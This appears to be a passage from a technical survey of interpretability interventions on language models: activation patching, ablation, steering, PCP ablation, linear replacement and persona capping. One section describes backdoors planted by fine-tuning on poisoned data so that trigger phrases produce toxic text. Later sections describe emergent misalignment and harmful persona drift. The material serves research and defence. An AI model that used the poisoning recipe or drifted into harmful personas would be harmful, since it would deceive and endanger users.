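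A successful sufficiency test doesn't show where the computation happens. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If we run the network on random words and patch in only that neuron's value from "Nobel Peace", the output is "Prize". The intact network needs the head, but the patched value already contains the head's result. A patch can also succeed through a pathway that the intact network doesn't use.

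### Why patching and ablation disagree

The two tests can also contradict each other on the same subspace. Khemais proves this for a simplified network whose output is a fixed linear function of the residual stream. Several parts of the network, which Khemais calls carriers, each add a multiple of their own direction to the stream. Let $c_i(x)$ be the amount that carrier $i$ contributes to the output on input $x$, and $s_0(x)$ everything else:

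$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

The patching-ablation dissociation theorem gives the change in the output on input B when we intervene on one carrier:

$$\text{patching from A: } \; c_i(A) - c_i(B) \qquad\qquad \text{zero ablation: } \; -c_i(B)$$

Patching measures how much the carrier's contribution differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large it is on one of them, so either measurement can be large when the other is small.

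If three carriers each contribute +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and $s_0 = 0.5$ on both, the output is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. The sign of the output is the network's decision. Patching any one carrier from A into B raises B's output by 1.5 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating any one carrier on B raises the output only to −0.5, so the decision doesn't change. An experimenter would therefore conclude from patching alone that each carrier controls the decision, but from ablation alone that no single carrier is needed.

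Both results are correct, and redundancy explains them. After one carrier is ablated, the other two still push towards the original decision. The patch replaces one carrier's support with a push the other way. In this example, that push exactly cancels the remaining two carriers, which leaves $s_0$ to decide the output. Ablating all three carriers at once does flip B, to 0.5. No later layer has to compensate here, so an ablation that does little harm is not by itself evidence of self-repair.

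The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a carrier contributes −5 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, while zero ablation adds 5 to the output. Mean ablation avoids this disagreement because it removes only what varies. When the mean lies halfway between the two inputs, mean ablation moves the output half as far as patching does, which is why the outputs in the two-neuron example went to 0 under ablation and to the opposite value under patching. Mean ablation doesn't avoid the disagreement caused by redundancy. With three carriers, mean ablation of one would bring B's output to −0.25, which is not enough to flip it.

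Khemais also found the disagreement in trained networks. Small transformers learned to look up the value for a key, with a marker token indicating whether the key appeared as itself or in a fixed disguise. In one of them, patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Khemais then collected the differences between the two formats' activations, found the few directions that accounted for 90% of their squared length, and projected those directions out of the layer's weights. The network still answered 57% of inputs correctly. The search had found no other module that was sufficient alone, so if redundancy explains this result, several modules must each make a weaker contribution.

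The evidence from a language model is less clear-cut. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, took five pairs of names in the indirect object task and searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for up to six modules that restore the right name when patched together. For Anna and Mike, patching the six modules recovered the whole effect, but setting the same modules to zero left 76% of the output difference between the two prompts. For Sarah and Tom, patching worked equally well, and zeroing the modules left only 17%. The theorem doesn't predict how large the gap between patching and ablation should be in a real model, and setting whole modules to zero may itself cause damage.

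### The language-axis study

*Steering the Language Axis* tests whether one principal component controls which language a model writes in. It covers seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters each, and about 1.32 million generated texts.

To find the axis for a language pair, the study ran 10,000 or 20,000 pairs of translated sentences through each model and, at every layer, selected the principal component that best separated the two languages, as described earlier. The steering formula was

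$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\Delta\, v$$

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis. With α = 1, an average English sentence moves to the average position of a Chinese one. The ablation was the mean ablation given above, with $k = 1$. Since half of the sentences came from each language, the mean lies halfway between the two.

As a control, the study also steered along random directions, scaled so that the added vector had the same length. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in the text that Qwen 3.5-2B generated from separate test sentences.

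| Intervention | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | 0.890 |
| Steering towards the other language | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| Ablation at an early or middle layer | not reported | close to 0.890 |
| Ablation at the last layer | not reported | 0.176 |

The English result comes from layer 18 of 24, with α = 5. The four larger models that the study tested at every layer also switched completely in both directions at some combination of layer and strength. The best layers differed between models and language pairs.

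In this model, the axis is clearly sufficient to change the language, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Each ablation covered only one layer, so later layers could have restored the language information after an early ablation. The ablation also moved an average Chinese sentence only about as far as steering with α = 0.5, well below the strengths that gave the clearest steering results. Ablating the axis at the last layer, where no later layer can restore the information, did switch the model mostly to English. The study interprets this as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that language identity depends strictly on this one direction.

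The steering results are compatible with such a fallback. In all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English, steering towards English succeeded without heavy repetition in a larger share of generations than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, the shares were 82.5% towards English and 6.6% away from it. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

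In one comparison, PCA gave a better axis than the difference between class averages. With changes of matched size in Qwen 3.5-2B, the PCA direction switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, and the difference of averages did so in 11.2%. For Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%, respectively.

Steering a model to reason in another language can also lower its accuracy. The study gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 science questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, which it answered with 92% accuracy. Under moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions and accuracy fell to 80.5%, mostly because some of its answers were no longer in a valid format. Under strong steering, it always wrote in Chinese and never gave a valid answer. When the model was instructed to use Chinese instead of being steered, accuracy was 85.5%, but it followed the instruction on only 70.5%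 of the questions.

### What random directions control for

A random direction shows how much a disturbance of the same size changes the behaviour, and this change is not always zero. Some of the larger Qwen models in the language-axis study drifted substantially towards English under random steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the targeted story attribute by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The direction under study still shifted the attribute by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but a single random draw gives little indication of how much other random directions would shift it.

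Random directions are an easy control to beat, even when there are many of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given direction, including those the later layers respond to. Vectors of the same length can also disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales each direction until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. It compares a direction meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B with 320 directions of each of three kinds.

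| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effect (logits) | Stronger than the real direction (4.23 logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Rebuilt from the same data with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions among the top principal components came much closer to the real effect than random directions in the whole space, so an experimenter who steers along a principal component should compare it with other directions in the high-variance subspace.

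The comparison with random signs is the strictest, but its result is harder to interpret. The real direction is an average of differences between paired examples. To make the control directions, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging. If the differences mostly lie along one line, the new average will lie close to that line too. A quarter of the control directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8, so the comparison was partly between the real direction and itself.

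A direction for switching from English to French passed all three comparisons in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although a slight violation of the test's statistical assumptions could invalidate the result. This supports the idea that language directions have a specific effect, though Luo and colleagues built theirs from average differences rather than PCA.

Controls for ablation have to be matched differently from controls for steering, because the experimenter chooses the length of a steering vector, while the size of an ablation depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/8,192 of the activation's squared length. When Jalal-Kamali ablated a random direction as a control, the number of clarifying questions hardly changed, falling from 21 to 19 in one half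 of the data and staying at 23 in the other. The wording of most responses changed, so the ablation had some effect, but it probably altered the activations far less than ablating the real direction did. Shuffling the change made by the real ablation across coordinates, as Kousar and Zia did with whole modules, would give a control of the same size.

Random ablation is more informative when it does more damage than the ablation under study. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed the directions from which a linear classifier could read the nesting depth of brackets, in small models with a 64-dimensional residual stream. This hardly changed the models' behaviour. Removing random subspaces of the same small dimension had a much larger effect, so the models were sensitive to losing that many dimensions, but not to losing the ones the classifier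 used.

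## Replacing a whole module with its principal components

The interventions described so far leave a module in place and change part of what it writes to the residual stream. Principal component projection (PCP) ablation replaces the whole module with a small matrix built from a few principal components of the module's outputs. If the network still behaves as before, those components may be the only part of the module's output that the behaviour depends on.

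*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) introduced the method to study backdoors. A model has a backdoor if an attacker has trained it to behave normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The trigger caused the paper's models to generate toxic text.

### Building the replacement

Let $f$ be a module that takes an activation $h$ with $d$ entries and returns an output of the same length. An experimenter replaces it as follows:

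1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record $f(h)$ for each.
2. Subtract the mean output and run PCA on the result.
3. Keep $r$ of the principal components, $a_1, \dots, a_r$.
4. Put the function $f_{\text{PCP}}$ below in the module's place.
5. Tune the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ until the network behaves as intended.

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

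The replacement measures its input along each direction, multiplies the result by that direction's σ, and adds that much of the same direction to the stream. If the input has the value 3 along $a_1$ and $\sigma_1 = 2$, the replacement adds 6 along $a_1$. If σ is negative, the amount added has the opposite sign to the input's value. Unlike mean ablation, the replacement responds to the input. But it has no constant term, so it doesn't restore the average output that step 2 subtracted.

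If every σ is 1, the replacement is the projection $VV^\top$ from the previous section. That section applied it to an activation the network had already computed, but here it acts on the module's input because the module no longer produces an output to project.

PCA supplies only the directions. Lamparth and Reuel set the σs with Optuna, a search program that tried many values and kept those that brought the edited model's behaviour closest to the original's. An MLP layer in their smallest models has about 33,000 weights, while a rank-1 replacement ($r = 1$) has 64 numbers for its direction and one σ.

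### A trigger word in a toy model

Lamparth and Reuel trained the toy models, three-layer transformers with 338,000 parameters, on strings of words without grammar. The vocabulary has 250 positive and 250 negative words, and a second version adds neutral ones. In the ordinary training data, positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on data in which 3% of the sequences switch from positive to negative words after a positive trigger word.

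Negativity is the share of negative words among the ten words with the highest logits. In the two-sentiment model, negativity averaged 0.01 after two ordinary positive words and 0.35 after a positive word and the trigger. Mean-ablating any of the three MLP layers reduced the trigger response to 0. Rank-1 replacements were then used for the first MLP, the third, or both.

| Two-word input | Original model | First MLP replaced | Third MLP replaced | Both replaced |
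|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, trigger | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| positive, positive | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| negative, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| positive, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| negative, positive | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Validation loss | 5.46 | 6.25 | 5.46 | 6.06 |

The three-sentiment model needed rank 2, and the match was almost as close. Replacing the first MLP caused the largest error, lowering negativity after a positive and a negative word from 1.00 to 0.86.

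Replacing the third MLP does not raise the loss, but replacing the first raises it from 5.46 to 6.25. An untrained toy model has a loss of 7.97. If each word is a single token, guessing evenly among all 500 words would give a loss of about 6.2, so the model with its first MLP replaced does no better than guessing on the validation data, even though it ranks the right words highest on two-word inputs. Replacing both MLPs raises the loss less than replacing the first alone, which is possible because the tuning did not use the loss.

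Lamparth and Reuel then scaled σ to change the strength of the trigger response. With the first MLP replaced in the two-sentiment model, multiplying the tuned σ by 0.8 lowered the trigger response from 0.35 to 0.20, multiplying by 0.6 lowered it to 0, and multiplying by 1.1 raised it to 0.42. The scores for the other four input types didn't change. Multiplying by 0.6 also lowered the loss from 6.25 to 5.96, so the σ that best reproduced the trigger response did not give the lowest loss.

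The edit to the three-sentiment model reversed the sign of one σ, made it slightly larger, and halved the other. Negativity after a positive word and the trigger rose from 0.23 to 0.41, while negativity after two negative words fell from 0.98 to 0.08. The edited model produced negative words almost only in response to the trigger. Strangely, the loss improved from 6.21 to 5.83 even though the model no longer followed negative words with negative ones. The two-word inputs are probably a poor guide to how the edited model behaves on longer sequences.

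As a control, the researchers gave the second attention layer of the three-sentiment model a rank-4 replacement. The trigger response was 0.30 with all four σs halved and 0.26 with the first σ raised by 50%, compared with 0.23 in the original model. They conclude that the replacements do not create the trigger response by themselves. But mean-ablating the same layer raises the response to 0.63, so the layer does affect it, and the control covers only two settings. A fairer test would search as thoroughly for attention σs that suppress the trigger as Optuna did for MLP σs that reproduce it.

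### A larger model

For a more realistic test, Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic comment. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text was toxic. This probability averaged 0.29 after prompts containing the phrase (the trigger rate) and 0.03 after prompts without it.

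| Second and third MLPs | Trigger rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Mean-ablated | 0.12 | 3.34 |
| Rank-2 replacements, σ tuned to restore the trigger | 0.19 | 3.35 |
| Rank-2 replacements, σ tuned to weaken the trigger | 0.07 | 3.34 |

The replacements restored about 40% of the trigger response that mean ablation had removed, but none of the lost language ability. Lamparth and Reuel acknowledge that the method only moves the trigger response rate in the right direction, and that it can't recover the behaviour if more than two MLPs are missing.

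The location of the backdoor is also less clear than in the toy models. Mean-ablating modules after layer 8 had little effect, which points to the early layers. But when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with one MLP's weights frozen, the trigger rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 whether they froze the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. They suggest that freezing part of a model changes where the backdoor forms.

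### Reproducing the behaviour and explaining it

The close match in the toy model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned σ on the behaviour the replacement is supposed to explain. The two-sentiment model has one σ and five scores, four of which stayed the same at every σ the researchers tried between 0.6 and 1.1 times the tuned value. The fifth, the trigger response, rose steadily from 0 to 0.42 over that range, so some σ was bound to give 0.35.

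The other four scores are more informative, but only if the model would get them wrong without the MLP. Lamparth and Reuel report mean ablation only for inputs containing the trigger, so the model might have got the other four right without any replacement for the MLP. They also used the evaluation inputs to compute the principal components. A useful control would tune σ in the same way for random directions. If random directions also matched the scores, the match could not be attributed to the principal component.

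The formula has a further limitation. An ordinary MLP neuron reads its input along one direction and writes along another, but a PCP replacement has to use the same direction for both, and PCA finds that direction in the module's output. Consider a module that copies the first coordinate of its input into the second coordinate of its output:

$$f(h_1, h_2) = (0, h_1)$$

On the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the module returns (0, 2) and (0, −2). The only principal component is (0, 1), so the replacement reads $h_2$ instead of $h_1$. With σ = 2, the replacement still returns the right outputs, because $h_1$ is twice $h_2$ in both inputs. But on the input (2, −1), the module returns (0, 2) and the replacement returns (0, −2).

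A PCP replacement can therefore amplify, weaken or reverse what the stream already contains along a direction, but it can't detect a trigger along one direction and write negativity along another. For the toy replacements to work, the trigger word must already have differed from other positive words along the MLP's output direction. This is plausible, since Lamparth and Reuel assume that fine-tuning changed the trigger word's embedding. But part of the backdoor would then be in the embedding, and the original MLP may have used the trigger information differently. The successful replacement shows only that amplifying one direction is sufficient for the trigger response, given everything else in the model.

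The authors call their results "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient". Later research on backdoors, such as *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), cites the paper, but PCP ablation doesn't seem to have become widely used.

### Fitting the replacement to the module's output

Linear replacement, a related method from research on model compression, avoids both problems. It fits a matrix to the module's recorded inputs and outputs without using the model's behaviour. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, give the standard least-squares solution for approximating an output $y$ from an input $x$:

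$$\hat{y} = Wx + b, \qquad W = C_{yx} C_{xx}^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - W\bar{x}$$

$C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $C_{yx}$ contains the covariances between outputs and inputs, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average input and output. $W$ can read along one direction and write along another, and $b$ restores the average output. For the copying module, the formula recovers the exact rule as long as the two input coordinates are not perfectly correlated.

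Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, used a variant of this method to replace whole blocks of Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it. Salfati recorded what each block added to the residual stream on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text, found the directions that accounted for 95% of it, and fitted a linear map from the block's input to those directions. The last block required 773 of the 4,096 dimensions, compared with one to four in the PCP experiments. The map replaced the block's 218 million parameters with 6.3 million and raised perplexity on other text by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11.3.

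Cruder changes raised perplexity more than the linear map did. Deleting just the MLP in that block raised it by 3.05, and replacing the MLP's output with its mean raised it by 4.51. The linear map must therefore preserve useful information that varies from token to token.

The last block was also the easiest to replace. The best linear map captured 93% of what this block added to the stream, compared with 64% for block 25, 58% for block 15 and 17% for the first block.

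A linear map can fit a module's output closely and still raise perplexity sharply when it replaces the module. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed exact least-squares replacements for every MLP in three small language models. In llama-160m, the map for the first MLP explained 96% of the variance in its output, but inserting it raised perplexity by 76. In GPT-2, the map for the first MLP explained only 79% and raised perplexity by 2.6. The activation function didn't determine how linear an MLP was. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but a linear map explained 95% of the variance in the second MLP's output in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-160m.

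Some of the best fits had high overall scores because of one very large direction, as with massive activations, and were worse for everything else. For GPT-2's third MLP, the linear map explained 99.6% of the variance, but a single direction accounted for 90% of that. The map explained just 16% of the variance in the median output coordinate.

Whipp also found that a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps explained about 25% of the variance in GPT-2's second MLP, while the exact solution for the linear map explained 95%. An analyst who relied on the trained layer would wrongly conclude that the MLP was highly nonlinear.

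### Why errors accumulate

When Salfati replaced five blocks of Mistral in sequence, perplexity rose by 151, far more than five times the increase from replacing the last block alone. Perplexity exaggerates the difference because it is an exponential of the loss, but the loss still rose about 19 times as much for five blocks (about 2.7) as for one (about 0.14).

The residual stream helps explain why. Let $x_n$ be the stream that enters block $n$ in the intact model, and let $e_n$ be the error that earlier replacements have already introduced. If a linear map replaces block $n$ too, the error after it is

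$$e_{n+1} = e_n + W_n e_n + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n = W_n x_n + b_n - f_n(x_n)$$

The residual connection carries the old error $e_n$ forward in full. The new map also acts on the distorted stream, which adds $W_n e_n$, and it contributes its own fitting error, $\varepsilon_n$. If every map adds an error of size 1 in the same direction and increases the existing error by 20%, five replacements produce an error of 7.4, compared with 5 if the existing error did not grow. The remaining original blocks then receive inputs unlike any they processed before, and their outputs can be unpredictable.

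Salfati identifies this shift in the activations as a second cause. A linear map approximates a block well only on inputs like those it was fitted to, and each earlier replacement changes the block's input. Over the five replacements, the share of a block's contribution that a linear map could capture fell from 94% to 60%. Part of this fall may occur simply because most of Mistral's blocks are less linear than the last one, even in the intact model.

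GPT-2 Medium gives cleaner evidence of accumulation, because *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) also measured the effect of each replacement separately. Replacing any one of the MLPs in layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve MLPs would raise perplexity by at most 34%, but replacing them together raised it by 246%. The individual and joint measurements used different samples of Wikipedia text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

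Balogh reduced the damage by replacing the MLPs one at a time and briefly fine-tuning the rest of the model after each step. Perplexity was at its original level after five replacements and 72% higher after all twelve. Fine-tuning can repair errors, but it also adapts the model to the test domain. Whipp separated these effects in GPT-2 by giving the original second MLP the same fine-tuning as its linear replacement. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 20.7 points with the original MLP. With the replacement, perplexity was 6.9 points below the untuned model's, which is about 14 points worse than the fine-tuned original.

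Erdogan and colleagues obtained milder results for Mistral 7B by choosing the parts of the model whose outputs were easiest to predict linearly. For comparison, they deleted the same number of blocks or attention layers, using an existing method to choose which ones. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The original model scored 70.2%, and random guessing would score about 34%.

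| Number changed | Blocks made linear | Blocks deleted | Attention layers made linear | Attention layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.1% | 65.5% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| 12 | 49.4% | 37.3% | 68.3% | 66.5% |

Test scores barely fell whether the researchers made eight attention layers linear or deleted eight. These tests hardly depend on those layers, so the small drop is weak evidence that the linear maps are good. The maps made a clear difference only when the researchers changed twelve whole blocks.

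Fitting one map across several blocks also limits accumulated error, because no intermediate errors pass from one replacement to the next. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) removed eight consecutive blocks from Llama 3 8B and adjusted the output of the MLP just before the gap, so that the stream after the gap was as close as possible to its original state. Perplexity on a word-prediction test rose from 3.1 to 15.9, and the model kept 91% of its average accuracy on other tests. Deleting the blocks without adjustment raised perplexity to 2,217, but the model kept 82.5% of its accuracy. Accuracy on such tests can thus fall only modestly when a model is badly damaged, which may partly explain why the results of Erdogan and colleagues look so much better than Salfati's.

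Shopkhoev and colleagues also tested restricted kinds of map. With least squares, an unrestricted map gave a perplexity of 21. A map that could only rotate or reflect the MLP's output gave 701, and one that could only rescale each coordinate gave 89. A PCP replacement is similar to the rescaling map, since it can only rescale principal components, but it also discards all but a few of them.

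## Editing language models along a few dimensions, and the side effects

Replacing whole modules soon damages a language model. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour usually edit a few dimensions of its activations instead. They can do this while the model runs or while they fine-tune it, or they can choose training data that makes certain structures more or less likely to form. Each approach has worked on at least one model, but the tests for side effects have often been narrow.

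### Capping drift along the Assistant Axis

A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters, some of which give harmful answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used PCA to map these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They told the model to play each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role.
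2. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and they discarded answers that did not.
3. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the remaining answers, which gave a vector for each role. Full and half-hearted portrayals got separate vectors.
4. They ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors.

Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance between roles. The persona components explained only 19–34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, so most of that variation probably comes from the content and wording of the text.

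The first component ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay close to one end, 3% of the way into the range of role scores. It lay somewhere in the middle on the next nine components.

This suggested that the main difference between characters is how much they resemble the assistant. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis without PCA, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average role vector. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend this definition because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component.

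In simulated chats, models mostly stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. A model's position after one answer correlated moderately with how often it answered a harmful question next (r between 0.39 and 0.52).

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. For a unit vector $v$ pointing towards the assistant end and a threshold τ, the formula is

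$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

If τ = 5 and the activation has value 3 along $v$, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the value to 5. An activation with value 7 does not change, whereas ordinary steering would move it too.

Capping one layer was not enough; the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded across roles. The 1,100 test prompts asked the model to adopt a harmful persona, and the unedited models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time. Capping reduced that rate by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

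These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from the same tests. They also replayed a few conversations with capping switched on. In one, the unedited Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, while the capped model responded more cautiously. None of the benchmarks measures role-play or fiction, which capping seems most likely to impair because requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant end.

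In both Qwen and Llama, capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis. PCA was therefore more useful for finding the axis than for choosing the exact direction to edit.

### Removing a subspace during fine-tuning

Capping has to be applied every time the model runs. An alternative is to restrict the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model never learns the unwanted behaviour. The main application so far is preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

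Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The researcher finds directions for an unwanted concept, using PCA or a sparse autoencoder, and then projects those directions out of the activations during fine-tuning.

A simplified example shows why this differs from steering. Suppose the model's value along an unwanted direction starts at 0, and the fine-tuning data is easiest to fit if the later layers receive a value of 5.

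| Intervention during fine-tuning | Value the later layers receive | Value the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Add 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Subtract 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Project the direction out | 0 | no pressure to change |

Adding the unwanted direction during training supplies part of the trait, so the model learns less of it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, called preventative steering, on three models. Subtracting the direction during training makes the model learn more of the trait, because training compensates for the subtraction. With projection, the value along the direction no longer affects the loss, so training does not push that value up or down at that layer.

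*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the subspace, it ran the unmodified model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Singular value decomposition of many such differences gave four directions for each of four topics, and the directions largely agreed across topics.

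After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Projecting out the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension instead gave a rate of 27.5%, although random subspaces are a weak control for ablation.

The subspace also overlapped with the Assistant Axis (average cosine similarity 0.565), so the projection might have worked only by disrupting the assistant persona in general. To check this, the study removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still zero.

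The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained on. Its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0, although the study had set the largest acceptable drop at 0.05. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all answers better will lower it. A fairer test of side effects would use a harmless skill that the model has to learn from the same data.

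The timing of the projection made a large difference. Projecting the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment. Projecting it out of the weight updates during training, rather than out of the activations, had no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). This is not very surprising, because that edit only stops certain matrices from learning to write along the subspace, and later layers can still use it.

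Other results suggest that the outcome depends on the method. The study cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, as the compensation argument predicts. That experiment used one 7B model and one training run per condition.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) preserved the intended skill better. It discouraged the model from strengthening a small set of internal features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% in relative terms across six domains without harming performance on the target task. But the misalignment returned after prolonged training, possibly because the model began to use other features or layers.

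Editing activations may not be the best defence against emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods, including steering with an "evil" persona vector. The best overall results came from mixing into the fine-tuning data ordinary training examples that an aligned model predicts much better or worse than a misaligned one.

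### Reweighting the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also edit a model through its training data, but use a low-dimensional summary to decide which data to change. They run PCA on susceptibilities instead of activations. Susceptibilities measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the training data.

To compute the susceptibility of an attention head to one token in its context, they sample many slightly altered versions of the head's weights $w$ and keep the rest of the model fixed. For each version they record the average loss $L(w)$ and the loss $\ell(w)$ on that token. With $w^*$ for the trained weights, the susceptibility is

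$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\;\; \ell(w) - L(w)\,\big]$$

The covariance is between the damage from altering the head and how much harder this token is to predict than the average token. Up to a constant factor, it predicts how the average damage would change if the token had slightly more weight in the training data. Wang and Murfet treat the average damage as a measure of the head's internal structure.

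Putting the susceptibilities of all heads to all tokens in a matrix χ gives a linear rule. If $dh$ lists the changes in the weight of each token, the predicted changes in the heads are $d\mu = \chi\, dh$. To get a desired change, one inverts the rule using the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

Take two heads and two groups of tokens, with

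$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

To raise the first head's number by 1 and lower the second's by 1, the rule gives the first group 0.5 more weight and the second 0.5 less. The first head's number then changes by 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and the second's by 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1. The target (1, −1) is one of the matrix's two singular directions, so the change in the data is proportional to the matching direction among the tokens.

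Wang and Murfet applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in a transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier, the model predicts "cat" when "the" appears again. One head records which token came before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this to find the earlier match and copy the token that followed it.

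Earlier work had linked induction to the second principal component of the susceptibilities, which explains only 2.2% of the variance, compared with 95.8% for the first. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores on the second component. Wang and Murfet therefore multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting.

At a weight of 0, induction heads barely formed. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained at a weight of 4 often had three.

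Every reweighted model also had a higher loss on the original data than the ordinary model, and the models without induction had the highest. Removing the induction tokens changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Part of the reason may be that the component, on the data side, contrasts repeated sequences with word endings rather than isolating induction.

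Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. A program could find repeated word pairs in the text with very little compute, so it would be useful to know whether reweighting those pairs works just as well. The method would have a clearer advantage for structures that nobody knows how to recognise in the data.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to that situation, small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. On the training data, comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets gives the same answers as checking the nesting. Some models learned the nesting rule and others learned to count. Held-out strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but wrong nesting, show which rule a model learned.

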